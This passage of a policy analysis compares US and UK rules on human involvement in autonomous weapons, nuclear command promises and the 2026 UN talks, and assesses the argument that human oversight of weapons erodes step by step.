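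This is stricter than the 2022 wording, because human involvement must now give control over a strike's effects. An officer who approves strikes with no real chance of refusing them is involved, but does not control their effects. Read strictly, the British text therefore rules out nominal oversight, but it gives no way to detect it, since JSP 936 sets no minimum for how much time operators must have or how much they must be able to see.

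JSP 936 also broadens the 2017 definition of autonomy, so many more machines qualify. It keeps much of that definition, but a machine no longer has to understand intent and need only be capable of "acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". However, the definition helps staff apply the rulebook and does not define or prohibit autonomous weapons.

People can be involved when engineers design a weapon, when a commander sets its limits at deployment, or when an operator supervises it in real time. Policy does not require all three in every case, and the hypersonic example shows that the ministry is willing to do without real-time supervision. In its reply to the Lords, the government also counted reports and investigations after an attack as human involvement, although these come too late to stop that attack and can improve only later ones.

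The Ministry of Defence declines to list acceptable or unacceptable systems. In its view, whether a system complies depends on how it does something rather than on what it does. The ministry accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but considers it "much more likely" that developers could find an acceptable way. In 2022 it argued that early limits would risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". This argument has some merit, because a ban on, say, all weapons that recognise vehicles could rule out a missile that is more accurate than the one it replaces. But without a list, members of Parliament cannot point to a particular weapon as proof that the ministry has broken its own policy.

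The British rules on targeting software are clearly stronger than the American ones. JSP 936 expressly covers programs that recognise objects in surveillance footage or support decisions, so a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that a program is not a weapon. Staff must label digital systems that contain AI and mark documents and images that AI helped to produce. An officer who receives a ranked list of targets should therefore at least know whether AI helped to produce it.

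The protection weakens at the point where the officer has to decide. The rulebook uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. When AI advises an operator, staff *should* identify other sources of information, so that they understand how much the AI may be influencing the decision. A headquarters that gave its officers nothing to check the list against would depart from good practice but break no compulsory rule.

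For every agreed use of a system, staff must record where people are involved and who is accountable, and they must re-examine this if the use changes. They must also analyse how tasks are divided between people and machines in every mode, including modes they expect to use rarely. These records come close to making the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" testable, because an investigator could compare them with what operators actually do. But the ministry commits only to as much transparency as security allows, and JSP 936 does not require it to publish the record for a particular weapon.

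Even the compulsory rules are somewhat flexible. The cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" the rules if they assess and manage the added risk. Older AI has to comply only as far as possible.

### Who assesses and approves the risk

The American directive requires named officials to approve certain classes of weapon, whereas under JSP 936 the level of approval depends on how risky a project appears. The project team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start and repeat it when a change alters the overall risk. The team must identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the people it targets, and rate the severity and likelihood of harm.

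| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers "by exception" |
| Major | A central body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency concerned, which can delegate the decision |

Under Ministry of Defence rules, AI "in kinetic effects", which includes weapons, merits "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses. Staff must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets policy, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". This could mean that staff must refer every AI weapon to the unit, or only those rated as high risk. If only high-risk weapons must be referred, one that its developers rate as moderate risk could proceed without any central approval under these rules.

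JSP 936 bases the risk rating on "residual" risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. Suppose a targeting program often confuses farm vehicles with military trucks, and its developers list an officer's check of each target as the safeguard. If they assume that the officer catches the mistakes, the rating falls and a more junior body can approve the program. But if the officer is short of time and accepts nearly everything, the real risk is almost as high as it would be without the check. Because the rating assumes that human oversight works, it is a poor way to detect when oversight has become nominal. Testing the officers together with the software would help, and JSP 936 does require developers to involve users in tests.

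Every major part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that projects have proper checks. Each part's board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When the forces use AI from abroad, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

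### What the responsible-AI officers reported

The Ministry of Defence published the first public summary of those statements, *Laying the Groundwork*, in October 2025. Seventeen organisations had nominated a senior officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the agency that makes nuclear warheads. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had built the rules of JSP 936 into their existing checks. The ethics panel had met ten times by then.

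The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". In all the statements, the most significant problem was a shortage of qualified people. Turning general policy into usable guidance for particular systems "remains an ongoing task". Some organisations lacked the experience to judge what suppliers were offering and wanted more consistent contract terms. The ministry said its staff manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level", though very senior officials or ministers might have to approve novel, contentious or higher-risk uses.

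The summary is evidence that the ministry has created the posts and started the paperwork, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons. It doesn't give the number of projects that received each risk rating or went to ministers, and it doesn't mention any project that an official refused or halted. The Ministry of Defence judged that governance matched the level of AI activity in each organisation, but readers have no independent evidence for this.

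The report also explains human involvement slightly differently. It focuses on the person as "the accountable actor" and ties the need for them to intervene to their legal obligations. It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Accountability is easier to preserve than control, because a commander can be legally answerable for an attack that nobody was in a position to stop. A progress report cannot amend JSP 936, however, so the stricter 2024 wording still applied.

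### Pressure on the wording since 2025

The ministry says the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 committed the forces to "world-leading innovation in autonomous systems" and treated AI as key to making them stronger. The October 2025 report mentions no new rule on human involvement arising from the review, and still relies on the 2022 principles and JSP 936.

The most direct challenge came in late May 2026, when the Financial Times reported that defence ministers were re-examining whether people must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that the forces must be able "to take the human out of the loop when required". He argued that adversaries would not restrain themselves. He also said some British missiles could already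 fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

Carns insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and he was right on the main point. The 2022 text allows a weapon to attack without real-time supervision if people have set its parameters, and it has never required a person to choose each target. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, warned that removing people from targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on the rules about responsibility and the protection of civilians. But the newspaper also reported that, according to legal experts, no specific British commitment explicitly forbids removing them. The policy does forbid the officials' proposal, taken literally. If human involvement were optional, some weapons could have none, and both the 2022 paper and JSP 936 would need rewriting.

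Ministers had an opportunity to do that. In February 2026 the government began a review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, saying they must be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". The ministry had also committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

Drone Wars UK reports in *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) that John Healey resigned as defence secretary over the summer, Wes Streeting soon replaced Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The government also published its long-delayed Defence Investment Plan. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that by mid-October the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written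 for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argued that secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors raised concerns about human control. The ministry had admitted in its own report the previous year that some of its organisations could not yet judge suppliers' products well, which supports part of that criticism.

On 20 October 2026 a Foreign Office minister, Uma Kumaran, answered a written question about how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In her reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), she promised "safe, legal and ethical development and use" and listed several international initiatives, but did not mention human control or human involvement. The omission is weak evidence of a change, because the question was about diplomacy and went to a department that does not write weapons policy. A better test would be to ask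 the new defence secretary Villiers's question and see whether he still gives the 2022 answer.

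## Promises to other states, and the stricter rule for nuclear weapons

The American and British governments have also told other states how much control people will keep over weapons. Their firmest promises concern nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration repeated the American one in 2026. They have promised less about conventional weapons, and that year American diplomats worked at the United Nations to weaken a text on autonomous weapons.

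### Nuclear decisions and the warnings behind them

In June 2022 the British Defence AI Strategy promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever AI Britain used in its strategic systems. It also urged other nuclear powers to make similar promises. The wording protects political leaders' authority but does not mention the warnings and advice they receive.

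In the summer of 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), published that October, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for the same actions, whether the president was deciding to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

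The word "informing" could matter more than "executing". When satellites detect what may be a missile launch, software separates the signal from background noise, officers judge whether the attack is real, and advisers brief a president who may have only minutes to respond. If the software raises a false alarm and nobody checks it, the president still makes the final decision, but bases it on a false warning. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be false, and a promise limited to the launch decision would let a government automate that judgment.

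Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similarly limited promise in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It mattered mainly because it included China, which was not a party to the 2022 paper.

| Promise | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| British strategy, June 2022 | Covered, as "human political control" | Not mentioned |
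| US, UK and French paper, August 2022 | Covered | Covered |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Covered | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned |
| US report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, May 2026 | Covered | Covered |

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that the Trump administration reaffirmed the commitment in 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new wording drops the phrase "all actions critical to", so on a strict reading, one person somewhere in the process might now be enough. The words "in all cases" suggest otherwise, and there is no public sign that officials intended a change. The reaffirmation matters more because the administration has rescinded a 2024 presidential memorandum on AI whose accompanying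 rules contained a similar commitment. Congress has also put a narrower version into law. The factsheet lists no reaffirmation by President Trump of the understanding with Xi.

None of these promises keeps AI out of nuclear command. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, found that all of them see value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All five accept the idea of a human in the loop, but it is unclear how far they agree on what it means. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that efforts to govern AI in nuclear command still centre on that idea. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the main nuclear powers had not agreed on any definitions and were not discussing how to apply the idea.

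The US and UK wording on nuclear weapons is still stricter than either country's policy on conventional weapons. It specifies the stages at which people must be involved and does not let officials adjust their involvement to the context. Its weakness is that nobody has defined "control" or "involvement". An officer who sees only the alarms that software passes on is involved in informing the president, but may have no way to notice an attack the software missed or recognize a false alarm.

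### The Political Declaration and the summits

The first international summit on responsible military AI took place in The Hague in February 2023. The United States, Britain, France and China signed its general statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

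At the summit the United States also issued a more specific Political Declaration with 12 proposed measures, two of which dealt directly with human involvement. One repeated the nuclear promise almost word for word. The other said that personnel should exercise appropriate care with military AI, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", which extended the American standard for weapons to every state that endorsed the text.

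In November 2023 the State Department issued a revised version that dropped the reference to human judgment and the whole nuclear measure, though it still said personnel should exercise "appropriate care". It kept the February version's call for a "responsible human chain of command and control" and added that training should reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. By late 2024, 58 states, including Britain, had endorsed this version, which does not contain the main American promise about human judgment.

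The US's own policy had not changed, since the 2023 directive and the Nuclear Posture Review were both still in force. The State Department revised the declaration after consulting other governments, and may have made the cuts to win wider support. But the cuts show how easily the sponsor of a non-binding text can remove its most specific commitments.

The nuclear wording returned in the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, which called human control and involvement in nuclear decisions "especially crucial". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, reported that about 60 countries supported the document, including the United States, Britain and France but not China or Russia.

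At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration. They included Britain and France but not the United States or China. The non-binding declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, much as the United States had done in earlier texts. The US decision not to sign left its earlier promises in place, but Britain could no longer point to a joint position with its closest ally.

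### The 2026 talks at the United Nations

In 2023, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of experts to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years.

By August 2026 its draft required human judgement and control and listed four measures for applying them, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). It also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep those requirements and to use the word "human" with both "judgment" and "control".

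A senior diplomat told Reuters that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty and had formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft.

On the final day of the talks, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarised an investigation by *The Washington Post*, they removed:

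- the requirement that weapons operate predictably and reliably
- a requirement to take ethical considerations into account when using them
- a requirement for people to review targets that AI had identified before an attack.

Human Rights Watch said that the final text had also lost its references to traceability, explainability, and the design and development of weapons.

The deleted requirement to review targets mattered most for human involvement, because it would have tied the promise to a specific decision. Neither the American directive nor British policy does this for every attack. Some of the other deletions are odder, because the Pentagon's own principles already call for AI that is reliable and traceable. American officials were apparently willing to set such requirements for their own forces, but not to include them in an international text that other states could cite.

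NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reported a warning from Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch that machines might now make "life‑and‑death decisions without human control". This overstates the text's legal effect, since the text was never binding and the final version still says that complying with the law requires control and human judgment. Panama complained more precisely that the group had dropped measures explaining how to apply judgment and control in practice. Turkey, which supported the American position, stated for the record that the remaining words created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control.

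The group did agree on a description of autonomous weapons, and in one respect it is stricter than the American directive, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the final day, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group's description depends instead on what a weapon can do. He added that a "specific group of targets" means one that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it picks the individual targets, it falls within the description. That reading would help with the problem of the drone swarm that arrives after a tank formation has scattered, because the drones could not treat every tank in the area as part of the approved group. But the description does not ban the weapons that meet it,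 and the chair's explanation does not oblige the Pentagon to change its definitions.

The member states accepted the report by consensus. The following week, American and British diplomats praised it at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate welcomed "tremendous progress in elaborating the human element" and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meeting time, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The British delegate wanted a new mandate with "broad support", but did not call for treaty negotiations or mention human control. France, also a nuclear power, said it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

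States decided the next step at a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Seven countries, led by Brazil and Austria among others, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a campaigner for a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At around 2:00 a.m., the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts of this wording, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

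ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the talks ended with an agreement to spend two more years working out a possible accord by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to get a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition, but Løvold's account of the final hours names only Russia as refusing particular words. The United States opposed binding rules, but it may not have needed to block consensus itself because Russia was prepared to do so.

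### Why both governments avoid a treaty

American officials argue that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and that states should first work out how its rules apply. Britain has taken a similar view. Both governments' reasons for flexible standards at home are also arguments against a treaty, as are Britain's reasons for refusing to define autonomous weapons.

Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change could let a drone that once needed an operator's approval choose its own targets. For nuclear forces, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons (2025)* recommends that states manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves, because an agreement would be difficult to verify. For nuclear command, *The Need for an International Law Informed Code of Conduct* proposes a non-binding code because a treaty seems unlikely,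 and cites the Hague code on missile proliferation as a precedent. Non-binding texts are also faster to agree. The Political Declaration gathered its endorsements in about a year, whereas more than a decade of UN talks has not led to treaty negotiations.

Treaty supporters answer that existing law lets each government decide how much human involvement is enough. Austria warned at the September meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* accepts joint political declarations as a starting point but argues that "declarations are not enough".

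Supporters can also point to a 2025 General Assembly resolution that looked towards future negotiations, which 156 states backed, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The coalition (2026) reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for starting negotiations, even after the deletions.

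Treaty supporters have the stronger argument about existing law, because a rule can apply to a weapon without specifying what its operator must do. The difficulty of verifying compliance is a more serious objection. Non-binding promises are also hard to verify, but a state that keeps a treaty while its enemy secretly breaks it may lose more than one that has only made a declaration. Løvold wants supporters to negotiate in another forum, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That would remove the veto, but the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and a similar agreement on autonomous weapons would not bind any state that stayed out.

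### What a retreat would cost

None of the promises on conventional weapons carries a legal penalty, and events in 2026 suggest that backing away from them has few diplomatic consequences. The United States declined to sign one declaration in February and helped remove safeguards from another text in September. Several governments regretted the deletions but joined the consensus, and no state is publicly known to have penalized the United States.

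The United States sent ten legal experts to argue for 15 hours over the September text. This is some evidence that non-binding words matter, because governments don't usually put that much effort into language they can freely ignore. The most likely reason is that the text could become the first draft of a treaty. If so, American officials were worried more about future obligations than about being held to the non-binding text itself.

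Britain signed the 2026 summit declaration and gave the UN an assurance about fully autonomous weapons in 2024. If ministers openly made human involvement optional, other governments could cite those statements against them. Ministers would face much less diplomatic difficulty if they kept the existing wording but decided that less human involvement was appropriate.

Withdrawing the nuclear promise would probably be the most damaging step for either country. It would embarrass the other signatories of the 2022 paper, and it could lead Russia or China to suspect that a computer might start a war and to put their own forces on higher alert. No president has an obvious reason to give the launch decision to software, so the American promise's survival through a change of president is weaker evidence of its strength than it seems. Governments have more reason to use AI in early warning, where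 it could save minutes. A government could leave more and more of that work to software without withdrawing its promise, and its allies and rivals would have no reliable way to find out.

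## The argument that oversight will erode, and the replies to it

Critics expect human control over conventional weapons to weaken in the same way, without either government announcing that machines now choose whom to attack. They think commanders will give up human involvement a little at a time, each time for a respectable reason, until the person still involved cannot change the outcome.

### Five premises and a conclusion

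Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, gave an early version of the argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). Singer, in *In the Loop?* (2009), observed that officials kept promising to leave people "in the loop" while accepting one exception after another, and called the result a "slippery slope". The Dutch peace organisation PAX also titled its 2021 report on arms manufacturers *Slippery Slope*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, described a "gradual erosion of human decision-making" as armed forces try to match the speed and scale of AI-driven warfare.

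Put together, these writers' claims make an argument with five premises:

1. Weapons that act faster, in larger numbers or without a radio link have a military advantage.
2. Waiting for a person uses up some of that advantage, so commanders always have a reason to ask less of the person.
3. Each reduction looks small next to the previous one, and once troops get used to it, it becomes the starting point for the next.
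4. "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate" are loose enough for officials to call every reduced role sufficient.
5. Nothing reliably restores the involvement that people have given up.

The conclusion is that human oversight will become nominal, even if nobody intends this and nobody changes the wording.

The international relations scholars Bode and Huelss support the third premise, arguing that using autonomous weapons changes what people regard as an appropriate use of force. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* adds that remote warfare has already set precedents for giving up control. If "appropriate" comes to mean whatever armed forces regard as normal, the standard for judging their conduct will change as that conduct changes.

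The fifth premise matters most and has the least support. Singer mostly describes pressures toward less oversight, which does not prove that nothing will resist them. He also cites a 2005 forecast by the US Joint Forces Command, which suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years, but CSIS wrote in July 2026 that nobody had fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy.

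### Why people might lose influence, and why they might keep it

Militaries have long left people out of some decisions to attack because people are too slow. The Aegis combat system, which the US Navy introduced in the 1980s to defend ships against missiles and aircraft, has four modes. In the first, the crew and the computer work out together what to shoot and when. In the second, the crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In the third, the computer acts without the crew but keeps sending them data, and in the fourth it does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The crew can override the computer in every mode, but that is of little use if they have only three seconds to think. Some military writers expect this pace to spread well beyond ship defence. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* discusses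 a future "hyperwar" in which human decisions almost disappear.

However, few attacks have such a deadline. A missile flying at a ship forces a decision within seconds, but a tank parked in a valley does not, and planners usually spend three or four days on an air tasking order. Automatic defences also tend to work in places with little to confuse a sensor. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But Ramos argues that they cannot replace human judgment in close combat on land, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. The point about deadlines no longer holds if commanders try to act faster than the enemy, because they then set the deadline themselves.

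A standard can vary with the situation without being weak. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who support human control, think a single protocol for every weapon may be inadequate, since milder control could be enough for some defensive weapons and very limited surroundings. But they tie milder control to particular weapons and places, which the word "appropriate" does not do. American diplomats made a similar complaint about other people's wording at UN talks in 2025, objecting that states interpret "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in different ways, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

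Large numbers of weapons also put pressure on oversight. Armed forces save few personnel if every drone needs its own pilot, so one operator has to supervise several. Singer cites research in which operators performed 50 percent worse on average with two drones than with one. An overloaded operator can hand more work to the machines or approve more of their requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, warns that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper checks.

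Commanders have their own reasons to resist the erosion of oversight. A badly supervised drone may attack the troops who launched it, and commanders cannot plan around a weapon whose behavior they cannot predict. When the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned that one person might unleash a million armed machines, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems replied that weapons needed an "umbilical cord" to a human, according to The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. Designers can also automate movement without automating the choice of target. The US Army once planned for two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots that would do many tasks on their own but still need permission to fire.

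This is a better argument for reliable weapons than for human involvement. A commander can make a weapon predictable through testing and strict limits, without anyone approving its targets. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes a similar approach, replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command" to ease the tension between the benefits of autonomy and people's reluctance to give up control. A commander's fear of hitting friendly troops also does little to protect civilians on the other side of the front line.

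Jamming strengthens the case for weapons that can act alone. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS notes that without it they fall out of the sky or drift off course. According to Singer, officers who disliked taking people out of the loop still wanted a backup plan for a robot that had lost its signal. But a backup plan doesn't have to let the robot pick its own targets. A drone that loses contact can continue towards a target that an operator has already selected, or fly home. It can also trail a wire, which radio jamming does not affect. However, the selected target may have moved, and a wire limits the drone's range.

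People accept exceptions for self-defence more readily than other exceptions. The journalist Noah Shachtman told Singer that they feel differently "about the counterpunch than the punch". Singer describes machines that automatically pointed a laser at a sniper, and quotes an officer who said that such a machine could just as easily fire a bullet. A 2006 Pentagon study discussed letting armed machines destroy enemy weapons but not suspected combatants, and the 2023 directive makes a similar distinction by exempting some defensive weapons that select only equipment. Urgency can also justify exceptions. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order to speed up the military's counter-drone work, and a spokesperson said the task force would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Buying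 weapons faster may leave officials less time to ask about human control, though it does not in itself reduce that control.

An exception with written conditions, such as the directive's exception for weapons that defend crewed ships, can stay narrow because an auditor can check whether those conditions are met. The erosion argument is stronger for exceptions with no clear limits, such as the directive's waiver for "urgent military need".

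Arguments about rivals often depend on guesses about their weapons. CSIS describes Russia as "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has" and treats Russia's V2U drone as a reason to hurry, though it describes the drone's autonomy inconsistently. Weapons built without those limits may also perform badly. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable", and made teams of people and machines its default. But that judgment is about performance, so it secures a role for people only while the teams perform better. If a more autonomous Russian weapon clearly beat them, the same reasoning would favour copying it.

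Supervising a machine can also make people worse at the job. An officer who spends months confirming correct recommendations gets little practice at spotting wrong ones. When the officer eventually misses one, the mistake looks like evidence that the human check adds nothing, and the officer may still get the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which people have no meaningful control over the outcome and are there only to absorb liability. Singer's example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after none of the 18 people in its command crew challenged the computer.

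Failures can also lead armed forces to restore human checks, but there is little evidence that they do. The Patriot accidents led American officials to emphasise training, which may help an operator use a veto but does not return automated decisions to human control.

Some defenders of autonomy accept that people will do less, but deny that this is necessarily bad. Schmitt, a legal scholar, argued soon after the 2012 directive that a ban on autonomous weapons would rule out uses that might harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do. Ramos's experience as a US Army Ranger lends some support to this view. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the information, though he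 still wants a person to make the decision.

If Schmitt is right about a particular weapon, less human involvement could be the better policy, but the official promise would be no more durable. A government that relied on this argument could say openly that it had reduced the human role and explain why, instead of calling whatever role remained "appropriate".

### From approving each target to reading the log

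Suppose a brigade facing an armoured force has attack drones and software that finds vehicles in the drones' video. Over a year, the brigade reduces its officers' role in five steps.

In the first step, an officer studies every vehicle the software finds and approves or rejects it. The drones are semi-autonomous at this step, and they satisfy both countries' policies. Officials often talk as if this kind of approval were required. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) says Pentagon officials have assured audiences countless times that policy would always keep a human in the loop, which it has never required. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that members of Congress use the phrase too. A brigade could therefore stop approving each target without breaking a rule, though doing so would contradict what officials often say.

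In the second step, the software now presents 40 vehicles at a time, and the officer has two minutes to approve the list, or three seconds per vehicle. The 2023 directive requires an operator to keep control over the decision to select "individual targets and specific target groups". The officer can still remove vehicles from the list, so the drones remain semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. American diplomats wrote in 2018 that someone who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgment, but the directive sets no minimum time for approval.

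The brigade also still seems to meet the British 2022 wording. JSP 936 is stricter, because it requires meaningful human control over a system's effects, which three seconds hardly provides. But an auditor would find it much easier to prove a procedural breach. When the use of a system changes, staff must re-examine their record of where people are involved, and the brigade might not have done so.

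In step 3, the officer approves a class of target within an area instead of choosing vehicles, and orders the drones to attack any tank in a ten-kilometre square over the next six hours. The American text is clear that a type of target is not a "specific target group", so the drones are now autonomous weapons and the brigade needs senior approval to use them this way. If it went ahead without approval or a waiver, an investigator with access could prove a breach, but with approval the brigade would be complying again.

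In Britain, staff would have to reassess the ethical risk, and a higher rating could send the decision to more senior officials. The arrangement itself fits the 2022 policy, because the officer has set the drones' operational parameters. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that this is inadequate because the person using the weapon has to judge, at the time of a specific attack, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Five hours after the officer gives the order, refugees might be driving along the same road as the tanks.

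**In step 4, the officer can only veto attacks.** The brigade extends the order to the whole front and leaves it in force for months. The drones start each attack themselves, and an officer has ten seconds to stop it. Under the American definitions, the drones are now operator-supervised weapons, but the directive exempts such weapons from its approval requirement only for certain defensive uses. If the earlier approval covered a broad enough mission, the brigade would not need another. The directive also requires the drones to stay within the time and area the commander intends, but here that area is the whole front.

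The British wording fits this step better than it fits the previous one, because real-time supervision is the first form of human involvement the 2022 policy mentions. But the officer has less influence than before. Human Rights Watch points out that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

**Step 5: Only the log remains.** Officers rarely use the veto, so the brigade removes it, and someone reads a record of the attacks each morning. The American categories have always left room for weapons like this. Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) pointed out that the directive's original text implied a class of weapon with no human supervisor. The 2023 directive does not list removing a veto among the changes that require a new review. Officials could reasonably argue that a review is needed anyway, either because the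 removal changes the algorithms or because their approval had assumed supervision, but the brigade could dispute both arguments. The rule is clearer for a ship's defence gun, which would lose its exemption because only supervised weapons qualify.

Under JSP 936, reading a log after an attack cannot count as control over the attack's effects. The ministry could reply that the commander exercised control months earlier by setting the parameters. The breach would be indisputable only if nobody had set parameters, because the 2022 policy calls weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement "not acceptable".

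The American text therefore has one firm line, between the second and third steps, and crossing it requires a request for approval but is not banned. The British policy requires new paperwork when the use of a weapon changes, but it has no equally clear line until human involvement has almost disappeared. In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked what guidance officers would get on which weapons and practices were acceptable. The minister replied that officials were exploring how to put the policy into practice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). The rulebook that followed two years later still did not give officers a list of acceptable weapons and practices.

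The change from studying one vehicle to glancing at 40 may be the largest loss of judgment in the sequence, and neither country's policy clearly picks it up. Before officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, the US Department of Defense requires a "monitoring regime" to detect changes in its use that could contribute to failures. This monitoring might show that officers were spending less time on each target, but the requirement is part of senior review, which the drones do not need in the first two steps.

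### What the evidence would have to show

The erosion argument succeeds only if people lose influence over the outcome of attacks. Performing fewer tasks is not enough, because an officer who no longer steers the drone may have more time to study the target. The losses of influence must also build on one another and persist after the emergency that justified them. The policies must also fail to prevent these losses, either because the policies do not cover the change or because officials rewrite, waive or ignore them.

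*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small reductions in human control until they had already given up authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over long periods and looking for thresholds beyond which people have little influence. A single photograph of an officer at a screen or a single policy text would not be enough to detect such gradual change.

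| Kind of evidence | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the rules | Officials widen exemptions or drop requirements, and later versions do not restore them | Officials tighten a rule they had loosened, or refuse to approve a weapon |
| Contracts and statutes | Companies or legislators abandon limits under pressure | A limit survives a dispute with a government that wants it removed |
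| Experiments | People miss more of a machine's errors as their workload or trust grows, and better training or design does not help | Changes to training or design restore people's ability to catch errors |
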